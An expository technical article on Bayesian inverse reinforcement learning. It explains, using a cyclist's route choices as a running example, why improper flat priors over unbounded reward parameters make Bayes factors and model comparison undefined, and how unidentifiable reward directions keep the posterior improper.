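# Improper priors over unbounded reward parameters in Bayesian value learning

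## Inferring a person's reward function by Bayes' rule

Bayesian value learning is a way of inferring what a person wants from their choices. The learner, usually a computer program, starts with a probability distribution over what the person might want and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes choices. In computer science, what the person wants is represented by a reward function, which assigns each situation a number according to how good it is for the person. Recovering that function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, although control engineers had studied much the same problem since the 1960s. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave it a Bayesian form in 2007.

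We want a whole distribution because behaviour underdetermines reward. Choi and Kim point out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there are typically infinitely many reward functions under which the same behaviour is optimal. Some AI safety researchers also favour the approach. Russell has proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian IRL as one way to put those principles into practice.

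Inferring a person's reward function by Bayes' rule requires a prior over reward functions. Choosing one is awkward because rewards have no obvious upper limit. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) includes among its options an improper prior that is uniform over all real-valued rewards.

### A cyclist at a junction

Suppose a neighbour cycles to work, and at one junction she can take the main road, which is faster, or the canal path, which is slower but has no lorries. Over ten mornings, she might take the canal path every time, or she might take it nine times and the main road once. We want to infer from her choices what she cares about and how much.

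The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It has states (at the junction, on the canal path, on the main road, at the office), actions (the turns she can take), and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the current state and not on how she got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step she has to wait for it. With a reward function R added, we can work out what she should do. In IRL, the learner instead infers R from a record of what she did, knowing (nearly) everything else about the process.

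Rewards arrive over time, so comparing two actions means comparing what follows from them. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir attach rewards to states alone. If each route takes one step, the canal path then has the Q-value

Q(junction, canal) = R(junction) + γ R(canal) + γ² R(office) + …

and the main road has the same sum with R(road) in place of R(canal). Subtract one from the other and everything the two routes share drops out, which leaves γ times the difference between R(canal) and R(road). For a one-off choice there is no future to discount, and the reward itself can take the place of the Q-value, as it does in the "stateless" case of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Write θ for the reward of the canal path minus the reward of the main road. A positive θ means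 that she prefers the canal.

Bayes' rule needs two ingredients. The prior p(θ) is the learner's distribution over θ before the first morning. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the data D, her record of choices, if θ had a particular value. Their product, divided by its total over all values of θ, is the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The total p(D) is the probability the model gives the data, averaged over the prior. Statisticians call it the evidence, or the marginal likelihood.

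### The probability of a choice, given the rewards

A likelihood requires some theory of how people act on their wants. If the cyclist always took the better option, a single morning on the main road would rule out every positive θ for good, which seems harsh on someone who may just have been daydreaming. The usual theory is more forgiving. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

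P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to her in state s. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β goes to infinity she never errs, and each choice turns into a hard constraint on the rewards: the option she took must be at least as good as every option she left. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule as the maximum-entropy distribution for a "satisficing" chooser, one who settles for a reward within some margin of the best on average. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

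With two options, a one-off choice and β set to 1, the formula becomes very simple. The probability of the canal path is exp(r_canal) / (exp(r_canal) + exp(r_road)). Divide top and bottom by exp(r_canal) and the result is

P(canal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)) = σ(θ),

the logistic function of the reward difference. It equals 0.5 at θ = 0, about 0.88 at θ = 2 and about 0.12 at θ = −2.

The same rule has long been used in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Researchers have since used it to rank tennis players and to train the reward models that steer chatbots, where the items compared are answers to the same prompt. For priors, it matters that the model's utilities, which correspond to rewards,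 can be any real numbers, and that only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Adding 100 to the reward of both routes therefore has no observable effect.

If the choices on different mornings are independent given the rewards, their probabilities multiply. The probability of taking the canal on all ten mornings is σ(θ)¹⁰. The probability of taking the canal on nine mornings and the main road on one, in a given order, is σ(θ)⁹(1 − σ(θ)).

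We can illustrate Bayes' rule with a very crude prior that gives probability one third to each of θ = −2, 0 and 2. The 10–0 record has probability 0.281 if θ = 2, about 0.001 if θ = 0, and less than one in a billion if θ = −2. The evidence for this record is the average of the three, 0.094, and the posterior puts 99.7% on θ = 2. For the 9–1 record, which includes one morning on the main road, the evidence is 0.013 and the posterior on θ = 2 is still 97.5%.

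The denominator in the Boltzmann formula is computed from the exponentials of the Q-values, so it changes whenever the rewards change. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless treat it as a constant. They write the likelihood of a whole record as exp(α Σ Q) / Z, where α is their symbol for β and Z is "the appropriate normalizing constant". They then fold Z into the overall constant of the posterior and drop it from the proof that their sampling algorithm converges.

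Without the denominator, the cyclist's 9–1 record has weight exp(9 r_canal + r_road). This weight grows when either reward grows, so her one morning on the main road becomes evidence that the main road is good in absolute terms. If the prior is uniform up to some cap, the posterior concentrates near the cap for both rewards. With the denominator included, the likelihood depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

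Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that a learner can safely ignore the denominator when it has the same value for every candidate reward function. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has length one, this happens only if the feature vectors of all possible behaviours form a sphere centred on zero. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. In their worked example, a robot learns at what angle to carry a cup. If it ignores the denominator, it comes to hold the cup vertically as β grows, even when its teacher wants the opposite.

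Later work in Bayesian IRL, such as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), writes out the denominator for each state in which the person made a choice. This version is the right one for studying unbounded priors, because the full likelihood never exceeds 1, whereas the truncated likelihood can grow without bound when the reward parameters are far from zero.

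### Estimating parameters and comparing models

Most applications describe states by features and give each feature a weight, rather than giving every state its own reward. Jeon and colleagues illustrate their formalism with a robot crossing a room, whose reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the goal. The reward parameters are weights like these or, where there are no features, the rewards of the individual states. A reward model is a family of reward functions that share a set of parameters, together with a prior over those parameters.

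So far we have only done estimation, which takes one reward model as given and finds which parameter values fit the choices. Model comparison finds which of several reward models the choices support. In one possible model, the cyclist cares only about speed, and her reward for a route is −w times the minutes it takes, where w ≥ 0. In another, she also cares about safety, and the safety term can outweigh the minutes.

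The two models can be compared using the Bayes factor, the ratio of their evidences. The odds between two models after the data equal the Bayes factor times the odds before (Princeton University lecture slides, 2022). Under the speed-only model, the probability of choosing the slower canal path is never above one half, so each of her records has a probability of at most 1/1024, reached when w = 0 and she is indifferent. Let the three-value prior on θ represent the speed-and-safety model, with safety counting for less than speed, the same as speed or more than speed. Its evidence was 0.094 for the 10–0 record and 0.013 for the 9–1 record. The Bayes factor in favour of speed and safety is therefore at least 96 for the 10–0 record and at least 13 for the 9–1 record. Both figures depend on that crude prior and would change with a different one.

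Value learning needs model comparison because estimation inside the wrong model can go badly wrong without any visible sign of trouble. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. They apply two models to her behaviour. The first assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from some random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The second allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter, someone who overweights the present and so keeps postponing things she does value. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Under the first model, more days of delay only increase the probability of the wrong conclusion. A way to test whether that model was right to begin with might help.

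People seem to compare explanations of behavior all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, open with a woman who is walking down a street, then turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, or have changed her mind, or have finished an errand. Baker and colleagues turned each explanation into a model with its own parameters. The simplest has one fixed goal and some noise. A richer one adds a probability that the goal changes, and another adds a probability of a subgoal on the way. They then scored the models against the judgments of volunteers who watched animated figures move through mazes. In the first of three experiments, with 16 volunteers, the changing-goal model fitted best. A value learner has no such judgments about what someone wants, so it has to compare models by the evidence each gives the person's choices.

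A person's choices can be weak evidence of their values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. When rival accounts of a person's values predict nearly the same behaviour, the choices provide little evidence for one over another, and the priors over the accounts' parameters can determine the Bayes factor.

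Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) remark in their review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, that one can generally ignore the evidence term in Bayes' rule. This is right for estimation, because the term is the same for every parameter value. Ramachandran and Amir make the same point about their sampler, which needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points. Model comparison does need the evidence term, because it is the quantity being compared.

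### Rewards without a natural bound

A reward difference has no built-in bounds, unlike a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, or a commuter's speed, which physics and traffic limit. With β set to 1, θ is the logarithm of the odds that the cyclist takes the canal path. Those odds are about 148 to 1 at θ = 5, about 22,000 to 1 at θ = 10, and nearly 500 million to 1 at θ = 20. No finite value makes her choice certain, so any cap on θ is an assumption about how often she errs. Capping it at 5 implies that she takes the worse option, however bad it is, at least once in about 150 tries. That rate may be reasonable for a choice of routes, but it is far too high for the choice between turning at the canal and riding into it.

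The unit of reward is also arbitrary, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A cap of 10 therefore means nothing until β is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir's proof of fast convergence requires the cap to shrink as the number of states grows. They note that the rewards can always be rescaled afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But with β held fixed, rescaling does change the predicted choice probabilities, which the learner uses to infer the rewards.

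Someone who does not want to choose a cap can use an improper prior, which is a non-negative weighting of parameter values whose total is infinite. It is therefore not a probability distribution. The simplest example is a flat prior over an unbounded range, which gives every value equal density. A density of 1 over the whole number line puts a weight of 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, and so on without limit. Bayes' rule can still be applied formally by multiplying this weighting by the likelihood and, if the product has a finite total, scaling it so that the total is one. Statisticians call the result a proper posterior. Whether the total is finite depends on the person's recorded choices.

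Ramachandran and Amir describe the improper prior in one sentence, in a list of five priors. Without other information, they assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The table lists their candidate priors for the reward r of a single state, with the total weight of each formula as printed.

| Prior | Weight on reward r | Range of r | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
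| Uniform | equal everywhere | −Rmax to Rmax | 1 |
| Improper | 1 | all real numbers | infinite |
| Gaussian | exp(−r²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ) | all real numbers | 1 |
| Laplacian | exp(−∣r∣/2σ) / 2σ | all real numbers | 2 |
| Beta | 1 / √((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax)) | 0 to Rmax | π Rmax |

In the table, σ is a spread parameter, not the logistic function. The uniform prior is for a learner who is "completely agnostic", and the improper prior, P(R) = 1 for every real vector R, is for a learner who does not want to specify an Rmax. The improper prior seems to conflict with their own definitions, which require the reward function to stay within Rmax. They recommend the Gaussian or the Laplacian for problems in which most states have negligible reward. They recommend the beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, although their formula is symmetric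 and gives high and low rewards equal weight. They also build a prior for adventure games in which neighbouring states have related rewards, using the Ising model from physics, and it performs significantly better than the uninformed priors. Their experiments test the uniform, Gaussian and Ising priors, but not the improper one.

Later authors have tended to use proper priors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer a person's liking for cafés and doughnut shops with uniform priors on bounded intervals.

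The last column of the table shows that the total matters little for estimation. The Laplacian formula integrates to 2 instead of 1, presumably because of a mistake in the constant, but this does not affect a sampler that uses ratios. A Bayes factor would include the extra factor of 2 once for every state, so for a problem with 16 states, the size on which Ramachandran and Amir check their posterior samples, it would be off by a factor of 65,536. Dividing by the correct total would fix this error. The prior P(R) = 1 has no finite total to divide by, so its Bayes factors are undefined.

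## Why an improper prior leaves model comparison undefined

A learner that needs a Bayes factor could compute the evidence using Ramachandran and Amir's improper prior, P(R) = 1, and the integral will often be finite. But the constant 1 is arbitrary. A density of 7 per unit of reward also treats all rewards alike and gives exactly the same posterior, yet it makes the evidence seven times as large.

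### The constant that does not cancel

An improper prior has the form c·h(θ), where h is the shape of the weighting (for a flat prior, h = 1 everywhere) and c is a positive number. The value of c is arbitrary because the prior's total is infinite for every c, so c can't be chosen to make the total one, as it is for a proper prior.

In the posterior, c comes out of the integral in the denominator and cancels:

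p(θ | D) = c h(θ) p(D | θ) / (c ∫ h(θ) p(D | θ) dθ) = h(θ) p(D | θ) / ∫ h(θ) p(D | θ) dθ.

This works as long as the last integral is finite. The evidence is the denominator alone, where c has nothing to cancel against. The Bayes factor between models 1 and 2 is therefore

(c₁ / c₂) × ∫ h₁(θ₁) p₁(D | θ₁) dθ₁ / ∫ h₂(θ₂) p₂(D | θ₂) dθ₂.

Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) write out this ratio in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* and point out that different choices of c₁ and c₂ favor different models. If only one of the two models has an improper prior, its constant remains in the Bayes factor, which is still arbitrary. The problem has long been well known, and *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) still lists it among the limitations on using Bayes factors.

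Always setting c to 1 does not settle the matter, as the cyclist's 9–1 record shows if we assume that the canal path takes two minutes longer than the main road. In one model, the reward difference θ can be any real number, with a flat density of 1. The area under the likelihood σ(θ)⁹(1 − σ(θ)) over the whole line is 1/9. In the speed-only model, θ = −2w, with a flat density of 1 on all w ≥ 0, and the area is 1/9,216. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,024 in favour of the model with unrestricted θ.

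If we time the routes in seconds, the detour is 120 seconds, w is the penalty per second, and the area for the speed-only model falls to 1/552,960. The Bayes factor is then 61,440. If we time the routes in hours, it is about 17. Her choices and the two accounts of what she wants are the same in all three calculations. The Bayes factor changes because a density of 1 per unit of w means something different when the unit changes, and a prior with an infinite total can't be normalised to correct for this.

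### Very wide proper priors

The obvious way to avoid this problem is to truncate the flat prior at a very large limit. Truncation makes the prior proper and fixes its normalizing constant, and the limit hardly affects estimation if it lies far beyond any value that the data support.

The size of the region covered by a flat prior matters a great deal for model comparison. Let the region have volume V, so that the prior density there is 1/V, and let S be the total area under the likelihood. The evidence is 1/V times the part of that area inside the region. As the region grows, that part approaches S while V increases without bound, so the evidence is close to S/V and tends to zero. For the cyclist's 9–1 record, S is 1/9 and a cut-off at ±B gives V = 2B, so the evidence is about 1/(18B) when B is large.

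The same point can be written as a penalty. In *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020) write the evidence as the highest value of the likelihood times an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1. For a single parameter with a flat prior, the Occam factor is the width of the likelihood divided by the width of the prior. With several parameters, the prior's width divides the factor once for each parameter. In *Criteria for Bayesian Model Choice with Application to Variable Selection*, Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) remark that getting a prior's scale wrong by a factor of 2 does little harm in one dimension, but in 50 dimensions it changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. A reward model with one reward per state can easily have 50 parameters.

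Suppose we take 25 Gaussian measurements of some quantity, each with a variance of 1, and they average 0.6. The "zero" model sets the true mean μ to exactly 0, while the "free" model gives μ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, so it lies z = 3 standard errors from zero. A conventional significance test would reject the zero model with a p-value of about 0.003.

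With n measurements, the Bayes factor in favour of the free model is

exp( (z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) ) / √(1 + nτ²).

The table gives its value for several widths of the prior, next to the estimate of μ under the free model.

| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior mean of μ | Posterior standard deviation of μ | Bayes factor for the free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 0.533 | 0.189 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.196 | 14.8 |
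| 10 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.80 |
| 18 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.018 |

As τ increases from 10 to 1,000, the estimate of μ stays the same to three decimal places, but the Bayes factor falls a hundredfold and switches from favoring the free model to favoring its rival. For large τ it is very nearly 18/τ, so we can make it as small as we like by increasing τ. This happens because the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior. At τ = 100, less than 1% of the prior lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all of the free model's prior probability is then on means that fit the measurements very badly, and the few good values have too little weight to raise the average much.

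The top row of the table shows the best Bayes factor that a normal prior centred on zero can achieve. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) gives the general condition for this optimum as nτ² = z² − 1. It also proves that whenever |z| > 1, exactly one prior width τ makes the Bayes factor equal 1. That width satisfies (1 + k) ln(1 + k) = z²k, where k = nτ². For z = 3 the solution is k ≈ 8,093, so with 25 measurements the Bayes factor equals 1 at τ ≈ 18.

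Lovric's crossings can occur at ordinary prior widths, not just at implausible ones like τ = 18 for a mean of about 0.6. With 50 measurements and z = 2, a prior with τ = 0.8 mildly favours the free model (its Bayes factor is about 1.2), and a prior with τ = 1.5 mildly favours the zero model (0.68). Lovric concludes that Bayes factors may be less suitable as default measures of evidence than some of their supporters have suggested. This seems fair for weak results like this one, where both Bayes factors are close to 1 and a sensible reader would draw no conclusion from either. At z = 3, the prior has to be much wider before the Bayes factor wrongly favours the zero model.

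### Bartlett's paradox and Lindley's paradox

Statisticians call the collapse of the evidence under a widening prior Bartlett's paradox, after M. S. Bartlett, who pointed it out in 1957. He was commenting on Dennis Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957), which concerns the number of measurements rather than the width of the prior. Lindley showed that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the hypothesis it counts against has a posterior probability of 95%. Robert (2013) reports in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that this happens at 16,818 measurements when z = 1.96, the prior odds are even, and the prior on the mean is as wide as the spread of a single measurement.

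The two paradoxes come from the same formula. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, shows that for a wide prior the Bayes factor in favour of the zero model is proportional to

(τ√n / σ) × exp(−z²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. Lindley held z and τ fixed and let n grow. Bartlett held the data fixed and let τ grow. Multiplying n by 100 at constant z has the same effect as multiplying τ by 10. Lindley had in fact used a flat prior on an interval and left the length of the interval out of his calculation. Bartlett noted that the length belongs in the formula and makes the posterior probability of the zero model, in his words, "much more arbitrary".

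The difference matters for a learner because Lindley's paradox requires z to stay fixed as data accumulate, and, as Robert points out, it does not. If the true mean is not zero, z grows without limit and the Bayes factor eventually favours the free model. If we took 100 measurements in our example instead of 25 and they still averaged 0.6, z would be 6, and even at τ = 100 the Bayes factor for the free model would be about 66,000, up from 0.18. Enough data can therefore overcome the effect of any fixed prior width, but not in the limit of infinite width, because for any given data set a wide enough prior turns the Bayes factor against the free model.

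Robert does not find Bartlett's result paradoxical. The more widely someone spreads the prior, the less they have said about what μ would be if it were not zero, until μ = 0 is the only definite proposal left. He writes that "being completely indecisive about the alternative hypothesis" means that we should not choose it. I think this is the right way to read the table, and that the mistake is using τ = 100 to express ignorance when it amounts to a confident claim that μ is probably dozens of units from zero.

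### Why the limit and the improper prior disagree

If a flat improper prior were simply the limit of ever wider proper ones, both should lead to the same Bayes factor in the end. They do not. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) works through the case of one measurement x with variance 1. Half the prior probability sits on μ = 0, and the other half goes to a flat density of 1 over all other values. The posterior probability of μ = 0 is then

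1 / (1 + √(2π) exp(x²/2)),

which never exceeds 0.285, even when x is exactly 0. If we replace the flat density with a normal prior and widen it, the posterior probability of μ = 0 tends to 1, even when x is far from 0. So the improper prior leans against μ = 0 whatever the data, and the very wide proper prior leans towards it whatever the data.

The ceiling of 0.285 comes from the arbitrary choice of 1 as the flat density. A density of 0.1 gives a ceiling of 0.80, and a density of 10 gives 0.04.

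*Approximation of improper priors* (Bioche and Druilhet, 2013) defines convergence in a way that clears up the disagreement. Under this definition, as *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (2026) explains, two weightings count as the same prior if they differ only by a constant factor. As the normal half of the prior widens, its density near any given point falls towards zero, while the point mass at μ = 0 keeps its full weight. Multiplying the whole prior by a constant cannot restore the balance between the two, so the sequence converges to a prior with all its mass at μ = 0, and the posterior does too.

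To get the half-and-half prior with a flat part, we would have to raise the free model's prior probability as we widened its prior. Robert proposed something like this in 1993, setting the prior odds on μ = 0 equal to the free model's prior density at that point. He now considers the construction flawed, because one can change a density at a single point without changing the distribution. The construction also brings back the problem of units, since a density is a probability per unit of μ and odds have no units.

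### A parameter that both models share

In some cases the constant does cancel. Harold Jeffreys, who developed Bayesian hypothesis testing in the 1930s, put proper priors on the extra parameters of the larger model and allowed improper ones on the parameters that both models share. For testing the precision of a normal distribution whose mean is unknown under both hypotheses, *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) likewise advises that the mean can have an improper prior but the precision cannot.

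Bayarri and colleagues prove that this use of an improper prior agrees with the limit of proper ones. Let α be the shared parameter and π(α) its improper prior. Take a sequence of weightings with finite totals that rise towards π(α), such as flat weightings cut off at ±1, ±2, ±3 and so on, and divide each by its total to get a proper prior. Both models use the same prior at every step, so the total cancels from the ratio of their evidences before we take any limit. This leaves a ratio of two integrals, and by the monotone convergence theorem each integral tends to its value under π(α). The result requires only that both values are finite.

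For the cyclist, we can compare the speed-only model, with a flat prior on w ≥ 0, to a model that has the same w and adds a safety bonus s for the canal path, so that θ = s − 2w. We give s a uniform prior from 0 to 5. For her 9–1 record, the Bayes factor in favour of the safety bonus is 512 times the average of σ(s)⁹ over that prior, or about 240. It is the same whether time is measured in minutes, seconds or hours, because the length of the detour divides both evidences equally. The Bayes factor still depends on the prior for s, and Bayarri and colleagues insist that such a prior be proper and not arbitrarily vague.

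The lemma needs the same cut-offs in both models. If we cut w off at B in one model and at 2B in the other, the Bayes factor is wrong by a factor of 2 however large B becomes. So it matters whether w is the same quantity in both models, and it may not be, because in the speed-only model it has to account for everything she dislikes about the longer route. Robert says that arguing for the "same" constant has "neither mathematical nor statistical validation", although he grants that it removes a major difficulty.

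Bayarri and colleagues themselves regard cancellation as a weak argument and give a better one for certain models. Suppose two models differ in the shape of a distribution but share an unknown centre μ and spread σ. Two observations are just enough to determine the centre and the spread, so they should not favour either shape. With the improper prior 1/σ, the evidence for each model is 1/(2|y₁ − y₂|), so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. This argument requires observations that can be shifted and rescaled. A choice between two routes cannot be, so only the weaker argument seems to apply to the cyclist's learner.

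### Tuning within one family

The constant also cancels when the models differ only in a tuning parameter and all put the same improper prior on θ. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, give the example of fitting a curve as a weighted sum of simple functions. The weights have a flat improper prior, and the analyst wants to choose the shape of the functions and the level of noise. Each setting has its own area under the likelihood, but all the areas are multiplied by the same c, so the analyst can rank the settings by area. Martino and Llorente call these areas "fake evidences" because without a normalised prior they are not probabilities of the data. Because the settings can still be ranked, they consider the usual rule against improper priors in model selection technically wrong.

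Widening a proper prior can recover the posterior in the limit, but not the area S, because the evidence tends to zero and S is greater than zero. This applies to each model's evidence on its own. If we widen the same flat prior in every model at once, the ratio of evidences does tend to the ratio of areas, by the lemma of Bayarri and colleagues. Model comparison can mislead if we compare an area such as S with the evidence under a proper prior, or if we widen the prior of only one model.

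This exception is of limited use in reward learning. An obvious parameter to tune is the inverse temperature β. With a flat prior on θ, the area for the 9–1 record is 1/(9β), so β = 1 is favored over β = 2 by two to one. Only the product βθ affects her choices, so doubling β halves the width of the likelihood and leaves its height unchanged. The ratio is therefore the same for a 5–5 record, or any other record in which she took each route at least once. The constant cancels and the comparison is well defined, but the result doesn't depend on which of these records we observe.

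### Improper priors with computable Bayes factors

Strachan and van Dijk (2004) argued in *Improper priors with well defined Bayes Factors* that Bartlett's paradox does not hold for all improper priors, and developed the argument in *Divergent Priors and Well Behaved Bayes Factors* (2011). They cut each prior off at a distance d from the origin and ask how fast its total weight grows with d. For a flat prior on n parameters, the total grows like dⁿ. If one model has more parameters than another, the ratio of the larger model's total to the smaller's goes to infinity, and the smaller model's posterior probability goes to one regardless of the data. If the models have equally many parameters, the totals grow at the same rate and their ratio approaches a constant, even when the two sets of parameters are unrelated.

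The cyclist's two original models, with θ unrestricted in one and w ≥ 0 in the other, have one parameter each, so this result applies to them. It gives a definite Bayes factor only after we decide that a distance in θ corresponds to the same distance in w. Changing minutes to seconds still multiplies the Bayes factor by 60.

The more surprising case is the shrinkage prior, which goes back to the statistician Charles Stein. It gives a parameter vector of length r the weight 1/rⁿ⁻². In n dimensions, the amount of space at distance r is proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, so the total weight at that distance is proportional to r for every n. If the prior is cut off at distance d, its total weight is d²/2 times the surface area of a unit sphere in n dimensions. The d² cancels in the ratio of any two models' totals, leaving a ratio of surface areas, which is finite and known.

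Strachan and van Dijk do not recommend using the shrinkage prior. In their formula, a larger unit-sphere surface area counts against a model, and that area does not grow steadily with the number of parameters. It is 6.3 for two parameters, 33 for seven, and only 0.5 for twenty. A model with twenty parameters therefore gets an advantage of about 64 to 1 over a model with seven before any data are considered. They suggest calling such Bayes factors "able to be calculated" instead of well defined. In their simulations, the shrinkage prior always ranked two richer models above the simpler one that had generated the data, while a flat prior picked the right model every time. In the abstract of the published version, Strachan and van Dijk (2014) warn against the "straightforward use" of these priors.

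The proposed alternative is to keep the priors bounded and choose the relative sizes of the bounds by a rule, such as making all the totals equal. The bounds can then be as large as needed. This is workable, but someone has to choose the rule, which takes the place of c₁/c₂. Other statisticians have tried to use part of the data to set the constant, as in intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors.

### The area under the likelihood

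All of these results assume that S, the area under the likelihood, is finite. If it isn't, the evidence under a widening flat prior need not behave like S/V, and there may be no fake evidence to compare. Bayarri and colleagues state the condition in their lemma, and Strachan and van Dijk assume that extending the region of integration beyond some distance adds almost nothing to the integral. The condition always holds for the Gaussian measurements, because values of μ far from the average in either direction make the data extremely improbable. It also holds for the cyclist's 9–1 record, because very large values of θ make her one morning on the main road extremely improbable. Her 10–0 record contains no such morning, and its likelihood σ(θ)¹⁰ rises towards 1 as θ grows, so the area under it is infinite.

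## What choice data do to a flat prior over rewards

With several reward parameters, the integral of the likelihood can also be infinite because some changes to the rewards don't affect any choice. Ramachandran and Amir use the improper prior P(R) = 1 with one reward per state. In that setup, at least one such change always exists, so the posterior is improper whatever the person does.

### Changes in reward that no choice reveals

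Adding a constant k to the reward of every state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The person collects an extra k at every step, whichever actions she takes, so every Q-value rises by the discounted total k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ). This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the Boltzmann formula by exp(βk/(1 − γ)), which cancels. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes k as "background" reward that the agent gets regardless of its actions.

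We can write each reward vector as its average k plus the differences of the single rewards from that average. The likelihood depends only on the differences. Under P(R) = 1, its integral is therefore the integral over the differences times the length of the k axis, which is infinite, so the posterior cannot be normalized. More data can't help, because every further choice multiplies the likelihood by another factor that does not depend on k. Watching several people who share a reward function doesn't help either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts in different environments reveal everything about the reward except an additive constant, which no set of expert policies can reveal.

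Adding a constant to the rewards is sure to leave choices unchanged only if it is added in every state, including the one in which a task ends. If the learner fixes the reward of a finished task at zero, adding a positive constant to the other rewards gives the agent a reason to delay finishing, so its choices can provide evidence about the constant. Ramachandran and Amir's prior leaves every state's reward free, so the constant can't be inferred this way.

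We call a change like this a flat direction because the likelihood is constant along it. The cyclist's problem has four states (the junction, the canal path, the main road and the office), and her choice depends only on R(canal) − R(road). It has three flat directions, since we can raise the reward of the junction, the reward of the office, or the rewards of both routes equally without changing the probability of any record.

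Richer reward functions have more flat directions. Suppose the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential shaping, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels, after discounting, with the potential subtracted on leaving it. Over a whole sequence of steps, only −Φ of the starting state remains, so each Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the choice probabilities do not change. If the potential is equal in every state, shaping adds the same constant to every reward.

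Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that only one other kind of reward change leaves a Boltzmann-rational person's choices the same. It moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If the canal path leaves the cyclist wet one morning in ten, we can add 9 to the reward for arriving wet and take 1 off the reward for arriving dry without changing her choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to infinitely many states and actions, for agents who also value randomness in their own choices. There too, rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards of events that never happen.

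The number of flat directions can be large. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count them for rewards that depend on the state and the action. With n states and m actions there are nm rewards, but the person's policy has only n(m − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n directions free. Cao and colleagues were considering the randomness-valuing agents, but Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann-rational people leave the same ambiguity. For 16 states and 4 actions, 48 of the 64 dimensions affect choices. If the reward may also depend on the next state, there are 1,024 parameters, but choices still depend on only 48 combinations of them. A short record covers only some of the states, so it reveals fewer combinations.

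This ambiguity is mostly harmless when the learned rewards are used to choose actions in the same environment, since these changes never alter which policy is optimal there. It matters more when the rewards are used in an environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that moving reward between next states can then give any affected action any expected reward. The ambiguity also matters for people who, like the procrastinating Alice, do not discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that even unlimited observation of such people may not show which policy is best for them.

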